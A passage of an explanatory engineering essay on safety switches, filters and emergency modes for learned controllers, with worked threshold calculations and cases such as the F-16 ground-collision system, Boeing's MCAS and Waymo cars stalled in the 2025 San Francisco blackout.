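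Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state. They omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and they report that the pendulum never became unrecoverable in extensive experiments. When they varied their model's parameters by 5%, the backup worked from every point they sampled on the edge of the ellipsoid. These results are good evidence that the pendulum stays up, but they don't provide the proof that made Simplex attractive.

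### What can break the argument

The switch needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state. If the care robot's sensor overestimates every distance by 20 centimetres, the robot will start braking with only 0.35 metres left and hit the wall at about 0.55 metres per second, even though every line of the backup is correct. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, addressed collisions between model cars on a laboratory testbed by using a Simplex design for the vision system that located them. The system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and also reported its confidence, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

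The switch also depends on a correct model of the robot. On wet tiles, the robot might brake at half its usual rate, which would double its stopping distance from half a metre to a metre. Recalculating $S$ for the worst floor in the flat would account for this, but the robot would then brake earlier than necessary on every dry floor.

The backup and the switch must also work as designed. Sha lists three properties to verify: protection (faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching machinery), timeliness (the simple component runs in time), and fault tolerance (the simple component functions correctly despite every fault the designers assumed might occur). Nesti and colleagues address protection by dividing one computer into two virtual machines. The neural network runs in one, while the backup, the monitor and the connection to the motors are in the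 other, which has its own processor cores and memory. On the pendulum, the monitor also checks that the network's commands are fresh, so it takes control away from a network that freezes as well as one that errs. The timing is tight, since a full exchange between the two virtual machines took up to 3.976 milliseconds and the control cycle lasts 4 milliseconds.

The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the learned policy and its safeguard fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the safeguard misses one in 1,000 of these commands. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. But if glare on a camera that both systems use causes a tenth of the dangerous commands, and also makes the safeguard miss them, one gets through about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred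 times as often.

This is why duplicates offer so little protection against design faults. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends that backups for learned components use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. On a small wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues gave camera images only to the high-performance side and based the backup on laser ranging alone. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation goes further and requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and isolated from them as far as possible.

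(Difference alone is no cure. Sha questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Two complicated programs by different teams can both be wrong, and a simple backup at least gives engineers a chance of finding its mistakes.)

Even when all of these assumptions hold, the proof covers only the rules that the designer wrote into $A$. It suits collisions, because the robot approaches a wall gradually and can stop before hitting it. When the woman falls, the flat is already in a bad state, and no command from the robot would have prevented that. The theorem about $S$ does not guarantee that she gets help. A designer can still put the ambulance-calling program in a separate component with its own trigger, and that component is worth protecting from faults in the network.

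### Whether one optimal policy would do

In decision theory, a separate emergency mode seems unnecessary. A task policy, an emergency policy and a switch between them amount to a single rule that assigns an action to every state. An optimal policy does at least as well as any other rule on the designer's chosen measure. If that policy covers emergencies such as fires and falls as well as chores such as laundry, a design with a separate emergency mode can at best equal it.

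Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Rethinking System Health Management*, accept most of this view but make an exception for emergencies. They criticize the practice of having one system plan a mission while another watches for faults and orders repairs. In their example, a solar-powered lunar rover has 500 watt-hours in a battery that can hold 1,500. With twelve hours of sunlight left, it has to drive four hours to a site, spend two hours on a scientific task that has a 50% chance of needing to be repeated, and drive four more hours to a charging point. A health manager that requires a full battery would have the rover charge for the first four hours. If the task then has to be repeated, the rover makes the last drive in the dark, with its heater running, and falls 300 watt-hours short. A planner that considers the battery and the mission together skips the charge, and the rover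 arrives with 300 watt-hours to spare.

In another example, one of the rover's motors overheats on the way up a hill. The separate health manager lets the motor cool, marks it as faulty and rules out steep ground, so the rover stops short of the summit. A unified planner alternates two hours of driving with an hour of cooling, and the rover reaches the top in time.

These examples are hypothetical and their health managers are fairly crude, but the first is a warning for anyone designing an emergency mode. In that example, the rover ran out of power because a component with a narrow protective goal acted without accounting for the rest of the mission.

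Nevertheless, Balaban and colleagues propose a separate emergency response, which they define as a process that maximises the chance of preserving the system whatever the effect on its operational goals. An example is putting a spacecraft into safe mode. Their main reason is that nobody can compute the optimal policy for a realistic system. No efficient exact method is known for this class of problem, so practical planners approximate by simulating a sample of possible futures, and it is hard to guarantee anything about the result. This matters most for rare events. Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 futures and a dangerous fault occurs in one future in 5,000. There is an 82% chance that none of the simulations includes the fault, and the planner then chooses as if it could not happen.

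An emergency policy has a much narrower job than the task policy, so engineers can compute and verify it before the machine is switched on. It can respond at once when the main planner has no answer in time, somewhat like a human reflex. It also adds a second, dissimilar layer of protection. Balaban and colleagues expect better sensors and algorithms to shrink the range of states that need an emergency policy, but still want one as a safety net.

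These are strong reasons for computing the emergency policy separately, but weaker reasons for giving it a different objective, because a separate policy could still weigh the mission against the machine. The best argument for the simpler objective of saving the machine is probably that the weights may be wrong. Suppose engineers set the value of a scientific reading at 10 and the loss of the rover at 100. The planner will then accept up to a 10% risk of losing the rover to get the reading. If the rover's remaining years of work make its loss worth 1,000, the planner should have accepted a risk of only 1%. A rule to save the rover avoids this error but gives up some readings that were worth the risk.

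In the woman's flat, an objective of preserving the system would be plainly wrong if "the system" meant the robot, because the robot would respond to the kitchen fire by saving itself. It should protect the person, and the robot may have to be expendable. A single optimal policy would in principle cover emergencies. But as long as nobody can compute or check that policy, a separate mode is the better choice for a few well-defined crises, provided the designer has chosen the right thing to protect.

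### Switches, filters and graded modes

Simplex replaces the learned policy's command completely. A *filter* instead changes it as little as possible. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the policy wants, the filter outputs

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to } u \text{ keeping the state in } S,$$

that is, the nearest command that is still safe. In the example of the wall, the switch made the robot brake at its full 1 metre per second squared. Braking at about half that rate would have been enough to keep the next state safe, and a filter would have chosen it. One time step later the robot would be on the boundary of $S$ and have to brake fully anyway, so practical filters also limit how quickly the machine may approach the boundary, which spreads the braking out.

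Filters can also allow more states than a Simplex switch, which is limited to those from which one particular backup can recover. A filter searches all the available commands, so it can use states from which some other manoeuvre would recover. For example, a robot too close to a chair to stop may still be able to steer round it. Hobbs and colleagues note that filters need more computation and make the safeguard more complicated, which goes against the original idea of keeping it simple.

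A filter is also a poor emergency mode for anything except preventing harm by the robot itself. It picks the safe command closest to delivering the laundry, so the robot still delivers the laundry but steers farther around the woman on the floor. The robot has to drop the task to call an ambulance, and a filter that stays as close to the task as it can will never make it do that.

Graded modes are a compromise between a switch and a filter. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, started with a small racing car whose neural network had learned to steer round a track without hitting the walls. It had never met a pedestrian or another car. Rather than retrain it, they added modes around it:

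| Mode | Distance to the nearest object ahead | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | more than 1.2 units | neural network | full throttle |
| Cautious | 1.2 to 0.6 units | neural network | controller that keeps its distance |
| Stopping | the only mode left below 0.6 units | swerving rule | braking to a halt |

The car returns to normal only after six clear readings in a row, so that one noisy reading doesn't send it off at full speed. Pearce and colleagues say two modes would have been safe enough, but they added the cautious one because a car that halts for every object in view gives poor service. Cautious mode also checks its own output. If the braking it proposes is too weak to prevent a crash at the current speed and distance, the mode no longer counts as suitable.

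The backup on Nesti and colleagues' rover also responds in stages. As the rover nears an obstacle, the backup limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then brings it to a full stop, which a person must acknowledge before the network regains control. The stop triggered within a tenth of a second when the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover wove from side to side, but the limits kept its speed down near the walls and it finished the course without a stop.

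This safety case has a gap, though, because the protection at the rover's sides depends on a property of the untrusted network. The researchers tested the frontal zones by driving at a wall at about 3 metres per second, close to the rover's top speed. They kept the side zones smaller, since the corridor was only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justify this partly by the fact that the network's output can't exceed 1 metre per second, a limit that the simulated attack removed. The rover survived that run, but one run at double speed doesn't show that the side zones are large enough.

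### Autoware's emergency handler

Autoware is open-source software for self-driving vehicles. Its emergency handler is the component that chooses a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, meaning the manoeuvre that takes the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Autoware Foundation's *emergency_handler*, a documentation page, lists six inputs:

| Input | What the handler uses it for |
|---|---|
| Hazard status | choosing a manoeuvre to suit the failure |
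| Ordinary control command | a reference when generating the emergency command |
| Estimated position and motion | checking whether the vehicle has stopped |
| Control mode | checking whether driving is automated or manual |
| Status of the comfortable stop | checking whether that stop is available |
| Status of the emergency stop | checking whether that stop is available |

The handler can order either of the two stops. It also sends commands for the gears and hazard lights and reports which manoeuvre is under way. The comfortable stop is for latent faults, which have not yet caused trouble, but an operator has to enable it, because the default setting is off. The same goes for asking a human driver to take over. If an operator turns that option on, the handler waits for 10 seconds after the last request before starting a manoeuvre. If the hazard status itself goes silent for more than half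 a second, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. (The documentation gives these times without units, but seconds are the natural reading.)

Treating silence as a failure is sensible, since a crashed monitor can't report that it has crashed. But the handler differs from a textbook Simplex switch in two ways. First, it acts on reports of failures in the driving system and doesn't check whether the vehicle is about to leave the set of states from which it can stop safely, so some other component has to detect the danger first. Second, it uses the ordinary control command as a reference for the emergency one. That may make the change of control smoother, but it could also let a fault on the ordinary side reach the emergency side. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the developers have guarded against this, and its entry under "Assumptions / Known limits" is "TBD". Both of the handler's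 manoeuvres stop the vehicle, which isn't always safe, as robotaxis have shown.

### What separation costs

A switch makes for abrupt changes. If the learned policy heads back towards the boundary as soon as it regains control, the machine can flip rapidly between its two controllers, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other components, and that passengers may find sudden interventions unpleasant. Worse, as Nesti and colleagues point out, alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer handles it badly. The usual remedy is to make it harder to leave the emergency mode than to enter it, as with the pendulum's threshold of 0.1 and the racing car's six clear readings. Some systems also *latch*, which means that the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear flight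 path or a reset by a person. (How to choose the threshold for entering the mode is a harder problem.)

The controller's internal state may also be out of date when it resumes control. Pearce and colleagues had to freeze their distance-keeping controller whenever there was no car in front, because meaningless readings could corrupt its internal memory. A care robot has a similar problem if its backup controller sets the laundry basket down. If the main controller is a network with its own memory, its internal state may still represent the basket as held when it resumes, and the robot may go through the motions of loading a washing machine with an empty gripper.

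The two controllers may also work against each other indefinitely. Suppose a chair blocks the doorway. The learned policy drives at it, the backup retreats, and the policy regains control and drives at the chair again. The robot stays safe but never delivers the laundry, since Simplex guarantees only safety. Training the policy alongside the backup might teach it to go round the chair, but would also change what it learns in other ways.

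Backups can also conflict with each other. An aircraft may have one system for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding other aircraft, and each could steer it into the danger the other is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that considers both threats before choosing a manoeuvre. Merging the backups resolves the conflict but gives up a little of the simplicity that made them easy to verify.

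The system that saved the unconscious pilot shows how far designers may go to limit such conflicts. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and, last, to prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem that it relies on has failed. With a broken navigation unit, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull *towards* the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance, but it also means that the system, by design, does not act in some real emergencies.

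Finally, a backup that rarely acts can break without anyone noticing. Suppose the modem that the care robot uses to call an ambulance has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any given week. If nobody tests it, there is about a 10% chance that it will be broken after two years, and nobody will find out until the robot needs to call an ambulance. With a test every four weeks, the chance that it is broken on any given day never rises above about 0.4%. The 747's control laws had an advantage here because they had been in daily use for decades before they became a backup.

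Automatic checks help with some of these failures. Hobbs and colleagues mention regular "heartbeat" signals that show a component is still running, and tests of whether incoming data fall within a reasonable range. But a heartbeat from the ambulance-calling program doesn't show that the phone contract is still valid, or that the gripper will let go of a wet basket. To check those, somebody has to interrupt the laundry occasionally and have the robot put the basket down and call a test number.

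## Deciding when to switch

Even a backup controller that works perfectly does harm if it takes over at the wrong time. The care robot can rarely be certain that there is an emergency, so its designer has to decide how likely one must be before the robot switches.

Let $p$ be the probability that the emergency is real, $B$ the harm that switching averts if it is, and $C$ the cost of switching if it isn't. On average, switching gains $pB$ and loses $(1-p)C$, so the robot should switch when

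$$pB>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If missing a real emergency is as bad as reacting to a false one, the robot should switch when the probability of an emergency is above 50%. In most emergencies a miss does far more harm than a false trigger, so the threshold is much lower and the robot should act on many alarms that are probably false.

### How often an alarm is real

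Suppose the robot's fall detector gives one verdict an hour, and one hour in 10,000 contains an emergency, which is about one every fourteen months. The detector fires in 99% of the hours with an emergency and in 0.1% of the hours without one. Over a million hours:

- 100 hours contain an emergency, and the detector fires in 99 of them.
- 999,900 hours contain none, and the detector fires in about 1,000 of them.

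Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms are real, or about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%, while raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change it, because nearly all the errors come from the ordinary hours.

(An error rate means little without its interval. A detector that gave a verdict every second and was wrong 0.1% of the time would raise 86 false alarms a day.)

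Now suppose that a response to a real fall averts 100 units of harm. A minor response, such as putting down the basket and ringing the woman's daughter, does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false. Its threshold is $1/101$, or about 1%, so a 9% chance of a real fall easily justifies it. A drastic response, such as unlocking the front door so that the neighbours can come in, might do 20 units of harm if the alarm is false. Its threshold is $20/120$, or about 17%, so a 9% chance doesn't justify it. At that chance, the expected gain is about 8 units for phoning the daughter and −9 for unlocking the door.

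### Responding in stages

The robot can start with a simple response that also gives it more evidence, such as asking the woman whether she is all right, and then reconsider what to do.

Suppose she fails to answer 90% of the time when she has collapsed and 5% of the time when she is well. Silence is 18 times as likely if she has collapsed, so it raises the probability that she has collapsed from 9% to about 64%. If she answers, that probability falls to about 1%, and the robot can go back to the laundry and perhaps check on her again later.

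The calculation assumes that the cause of a false alarm doesn't also keep her from answering. But if many false alarms happen because she has dozed off on the rug, she often won't answer for the same reason. If she fails to answer in 40% of false alarms, silence raises the probability that the alarm is real to only about 18%.

A later stage should also count only the harm it averts beyond what the earlier stages avert. If ringing the daughter already averts 70 of the 100 units, unlocking the door adds at most 30, and its threshold rises from 17% to $20/50$, or 40%. A 64% chance of an emergency still justifies opening the door, but an 18% chance no longer does.

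Aviation engineers have proposed a similar sequence for airliners. *Helping Hand* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes an automatic recovery system that would act only if a collision was seconds away and the crew had ignored a warning or responded to it wrongly or too late. A false warning does little harm. Warning first also gives the system better evidence for deciding whether to take over, since a crew that is awake and has a good reason for flying low will usually respond.

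Even for a minor action such as a phone call, the harm from a false alarm, $C$, should include the later emergencies that people will miss because of it. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that excessive nuisance warnings were the main limitation of ground-collision systems at the time, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation of an open-source version for small aircraft, adds that pilots switch off a system that constantly interferes. Suppose each false alarm carries a 1% chance that the woman unplugs the robot for good, and the robot would otherwise have averted one more emergency worth 100 units. That adds 1 to $C$, which doubles $C$ for the phone call and raises the call's threshold to about 2%.

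### What the trigger measures

The formula needs a probability, but most triggers measure something else that a designer hopes will track it. The table compares four common types.

| Type of trigger | Fires when | False trigger | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | a measurement crosses a set value | burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm | a fire smoulders behind a closed door |
| Predicted loss of recoverability | the next command could lead to a state from which the backup cannot recover | the model assumes wet tiles when the floor is dry | the model assumes dry tiles when the floor is wet |
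| Low policy confidence | no action stands out as best | there are two equally good ways round a chair | the policy steers confidently round the woman |
| Unfamiliar input | the input differs from the training data | the family puts up a Christmas tree | the collapse looks like an ordinary nap |

Fixed limits are the easiest to check and the crudest. A rule that fires within half a metre of a wall does so whether the robot is about to hit the wall or moving away from it. Predicting whether the robot can still recover, as a Simplex switch does, takes speed and direction into account but requires an accurate model of the robot.

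The last two types measure whether the learned policy is reliable, not whether anyone is in danger. A designer can estimate confidence from the probability the policy gives to its preferred action, or from how much several trained copies of the network disagree. A second model can detect unfamiliar input by measuring how far a camera image lies from the training images. None of these scores is the $p$ in the formula. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance only after someone has checked that events with that score happen nine times in ten, and emergencies are too rare to check this well.

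Triggers based on doubt about the policy suit a restrictive mode, such as slowing down, because doubt is a reason to rely on the policy less. If a Christmas tree in the hallway confuses the robot, that doesn't justify letting it do things it normally can't, such as unlocking the front door.

### Learning the switch

A designer can train the switch instead of choosing a limit by hand. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated drone with six rotors. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone along a planned route inside a box of permitted airspace. Random winds were strong enough to carry it out of the box on about a quarter of flights. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the flight, so the drone could not switch back to the autopilot.

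At each step, the switch could deploy the parachute or let the autopilot continue. It received a reward of −1 if the drone left the box, −α if the switch deployed the parachute, and 0 otherwise. Raising α makes the switch less likely to deploy the parachute.

The charge α is the threshold from the start of this section. If the parachute always keeps the drone in the box and the switch has one last chance to use it, continuing has an expected loss of $p$, while deploying has a loss of α whether or not it was necessary. The switch should therefore deploy when $p>\alpha$. In the earlier notation, a false trigger has a loss of $C=\alpha$ and a correct one saves $B=1-\alpha$, so $C/(B+C)=\alpha$. If a designer sets α to 0.1, the switch should deploy the parachute when the risk exceeds 10%. Before the last chance, the switch can also wait and decide later.

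The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but Lazarus and colleagues gave the switch only nine: three distances to the edge of the box, three components of speed, two of wind, and whether the parachute was already open. For each action, the switch multiplied these variables by learned weights and added the results to get a score. It then took the action with the higher score. The researchers ruled out a neural network because engineers would have had to verify it too.

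Any one-way emergency mode would cause a problem in training, because reinforcement learning usually explores by trying random actions. If the switch randomly deploys the parachute with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, a 1,000-step flight has a 63% chance of ending early, and training rarely covers what happens when the autopilot stays in control. In the first attempts, the trained switch deployed the parachute on every flight. The researchers solved this by starting training with flights controlled by a hand-written rule that opened the parachute within a fixed distance of the edge.

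They then compared the learned switch with that rule over a range of settings. At the same rate of parachute deployment, the learned switch kept the drone inside the box more often. This is good evidence that the extra information helps, but the hand-written rule was a weak baseline because it ignored both speed and wind. A rule that predicted the drone's path might have done as well without any learning.

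A switch trained on data where emergencies are common may also be far too quick to act in service, where they are rarer, unless someone corrects for the difference. Suppose a quarter of training flights leave the box, and a certain combination of wind and position is three times as common on those flights as on the rest. A flight with that combination then has a 50% chance of leaving. If only one flight in 10,000 left the box in service, and the ratio stayed the same, the chance would be about 0.03%.

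### Fallback conditions in a simulated network

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) describes triggers based on uncertainty. Five software agents defend a simulated company network against an attacker for 500 steps. They can restore an infected machine, which takes it offline, or block traffic between parts of the network. Each episode has a budget of 50 restorations, 10 restorations without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 firewall changes.

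In the full design, three conditions can make an agent fall back on "Sleep", an action that does nothing:

1. The policy gives its preferred action a probability below a set minimum.
2. A budget has run out, and the proposed action would draw on it.
3. The predicted risk to the network varies too much between the candidate actions, with a standard deviation above 0.7.

Almost every switch will come from the second condition. The first can't be met at its default minimum of zero, because no probability is lower than that. The third has a limit that is almost out of reach. Predicted risk is a number between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 (though it could just reach 0.71 with only two candidates and the formula for small samples). Even with a lower limit, the third condition would be an odd test of unfamiliarity. A large spread means that the choice of action matters a great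 deal, which is also true in a familiar emergency where one action would stop the attack.

The budget condition caps the total cost of interventions, so it isn't evidence of an emergency either, and it may prevent a repair while the attack is still going on.

Silva also penalises the learning agents for being overridden. On each step, the penalty is 1 if the safeguard intervened and 0 if it did not, minus the average intervention rate in that training batch. Penalising the policy should lead it to propose fewer actions that need replacing, whereas Lazarus and colleagues penalise the switch for intervening, which raises its threshold. Silva's penalty probably has little effect here, because its weight is only 0.01 and the agent's ordinary rewards average about −16 a step.

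Agents trained on reward alone exceeded the restoration budget in every episode, averaging 311 to 430 restorations. The table compares the constrained agents with one of these reward-only agents and with agents that always sleep.

| Agents | Episodes over the restoration budget | Mean score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone, with a graph network | 100% | −3,979 |
| Constrained training and the budget condition only | 0.3% | −6,992 |
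| Full design | 13.8% | −8,144 |
| Always sleep | 0% | −6,792 |

In Silva's experiment, agents that did nothing stayed within budget and scored higher than either constrained design. This weakens Silva's explanation that the constrained agents lost score because they had to stay within budget. The experiment also offers little evidence that these agents intervene at the right times, since an agent can stay within budget by missing emergencies.

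A predictive trigger did somewhat better. Silva trained a model on the last eight steps of each history to estimate the chance that an action would lead to exceeding a budget within the next 100 steps, and rejected actions with more than a 5% risk of exceeding the restoration budget. The full design then exceeded that budget in 5% of episodes and scored −7,331. These results come from a single run of 100 episodes, and the agents still exceeded the firewall budget 31% of the time.

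### Waiting until the last moment

The threshold formula compares switching now with never switching. Waiting for more evidence is often better than either, as long as the backup can still prevent the harm. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on fighter aircraft, which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, depends on waiting in this way.

Ground collisions account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the autopilot system that prevents them. These stakes are a reason to trigger the autopilot early, but an early trigger would mostly interrupt conscious pilots, who dive at the ground on purpose and nearly always pull up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot is unconscious in one dive out of 10,000. Five seconds before the autopilot's last chance to save the aircraft, all 10,000 pilots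 are still diving, so the probability of an emergency is 0.01%. Half a second before that last chance, only the unconscious pilot and four conscious ones are still diving. The probability has risen to 20%, and the autopilot can still prevent the crash.

The system therefore predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

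To find out how late the trigger should be, the developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up as late as they comfortably could. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The tests measured time to impact, whereas earlier work had used height above the ground. Time makes more sense, because 1,000 feet is ample in level flight but gives a pilot only about one second in a dive at 1,000 feet per second.

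These tests gave the developers a *nuisance budget*, the time between when pilots would no longer regard a recovery as a nuisance and when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. The system has to trigger within this short interval despite the combined errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

An automatic recovery that triggers late leaves almost no time for anyone to correct it, which makes it harder to decide whether a pilot should be able to override it. In test flights that NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, describes, a pilot overrode the autopilot in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds, and the aircraft lost hundreds of extra feet of height as a result.

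Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The sample is small and test pilots are unusual, but the finding fits Huffman and colleagues' account of pilots who ignored earlier warnings. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches, so that it doesn't surprise them. Lyons and colleagues caution that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

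*FAA VAIL Project* reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground in the eight or more years since the system was installed. The same approach has had less success with light aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2024) tested a NASA-designed version with a model of a small Cessna. In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, it prevented 98.45% of the collisions. The researchers then ran it on data from over 8,000 real flights around Van Nuys airport in California, and it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once on 34.05% of them.

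Most of these false triggers were near runways, where pilots landing normally also head for the ground. Some may come from the data, since the researchers had to reconstruct quantities such as bank angle from recorded positions. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects regulators to limit nuisance rates as well as unsafe behaviour, and a system that intervened on a third of flights would probably soon be switched off. Hook and colleagues also found that most simulated recoveries began well clear of the terrain, which suggests that the system could intervene later.

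How long the monitor can wait before switching depends on the backup. A fighter's powerful engine lets it climb steeply, so the last safe moment to switch comes late. Light aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly, so FAA VAIL Project gives them three escape manoeuvres: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. The monitor doesn't have to act until the last safe manoeuvre is about to become unsafe. Improving the backup can therefore reduce false triggers without any change to the sensors.

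The care robot can use late triggering for walls and stairs, where its own motion creates the danger and the last safe moment is fairly predictable. It can't do the same when the woman falls, because every minute she lies there may make her condition worse. It can reasonably wait 20 seconds for her to answer a question, but it would be wrong to wait until the last moment at which an ambulance could still save her life, which nobody could predict anyway.

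### MCAS and the single sensor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a trigger depends on one sensor. MCAS was part of the aircraft's ordinary flight controls, but it worked like an emergency mode. If the nose rose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

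In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Both $p$ and $C$ were wrong. A stuck sensor produces hundreds of readings that all seem to confirm an emergency, but because they share the same fault, together they provide no more evidence than one reading. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a mistaken activation, so it greatly underestimated the harm a false trigger could do. The crews had several other warnings to deal with at once, some of them from the same faulty sensor.

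Requiring two sensors to agree makes false triggers much rarer. Suppose each sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor triggers falsely at that rate. If both must agree and they fail independently, the rate falls to one in 10 billion. But a fault in either sensor then disables the system, on about one flight in 50,000. That is a good trade for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The redesigned version compares the two sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

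For the woman in the hallway, the same rule could be a mistake. If a wristband and a camera each detect 90% of falls independently, requiring both to agree would detect only 81%, and shutting down whenever they disagreed would leave her alone when she may have fallen. Here it is better to require more evidence for more serious responses. A fall detected by either sensor could make the robot ask whether she is all right, and a fall detected by both could make it unlock the door.

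### Switching back

Under the formula alone, the robot would enter the emergency mode when the probability rises above 17% and leave it when the probability falls below 17%. In practice, the condition for leaving should be stricter.

One reason is that switching has a cost of its own, such as setting down the basket or startling the woman. Call this cost $K$, and suppose the robot reconsiders once per interval, with $B$ and $C$ now measuring the benefit and cost of one interval in the emergency mode. Switching in is worthwhile over that interval only if $pB-(1-p)C>K$, and switching out only if $(1-p)C-pB>K$. This gives two thresholds:

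$$p_{\text{enter}}=\frac{C+K}{B+C},\qquad p_{\text{leave}}=\frac{C-K}{B+C}.$$

With $B=100$, $C=20$ and $K=10$, the robot enters emergency mode at 25% and leaves it at about 8%. Between those thresholds, it stays in its current mode. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

Noise is another reason to leave a gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving backup control. Suppose the backup takes over when a danger index reaches 1, and the true value is exactly 1. With one threshold and ten readings a second, random error would put about half the readings on each side, and the machine would change controllers about five times a second. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the backup keeps control until a reading falls below 0.8, a false exit requires an error of four standard deviations,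 which happens about once an hour.

When the controllers cause the oscillation, as in the standoff over the chair in the doorway, a gap makes each cycle longer but doesn't stop the oscillation. A low reading while the backup is in control shows that the backup can handle the situation, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when the policy returns. A better test would check the command the policy is currently proposing and let the policy resume only if that command is also safe.

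Where rapid alternation could make the machine unstable, a standard remedy in control theory is a minimum time between switches. Suppose each controller shrinks a disturbance in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, and each change of controller can enlarge it by a factor of at most $\mu$. The disturbance still dies away if the machine stays with each controller for longer than

$$\tau=\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

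If the active controller halves a disturbance every second and a switch can multiply it by four, the machine should wait more than two seconds between switches. This assumes that both controllers steer towards the same state, as they do when balancing a pendulum, so it doesn't cover a robot whose normal policy delivers laundry and whose backup controller brings it to a stop. The minimum wait should apply only to leaving the emergency mode, since a robot that has just resumed work may need to stop again at once.

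The fighter system takes over when the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain. It keeps pulling up until clearance is assured, and only then returns control to the pilot. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft dives again, the system has to recover it again.

MCAS had no adequate exit condition. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. The Lion Air captain raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it back down. The redesigned system can activate only once for each period of high readings, and it can't move the stabiliser farther than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

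A care robot could have a similar limit. If it enters the emergency mode three times in ten minutes for the same reason, something is wrong with the policy, the sensor or the exit condition, and a fourth attempt is unlikely to help. It should then stay in the emergency mode, if that is safe, and call someone.

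## When stopping is the wrong response

A robot that stops and waits for help is safe only if it has stopped somewhere safe and the help arrives. Most of the evidence about what happens when these conditions aren't met comes from robotaxis, because they stop in public streets where other people need to get past.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's own account of the outage, explains how its cars were meant to handle dark signals. The software treats them as four-way stops, so the car stops and then takes its turn. In unclear situations, the car can also send a "confirmation check" to a remote operator for guidance. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early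 in its service, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

This time, so many cars sent requests at once that the operators fell behind, and the cars waited where they were. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

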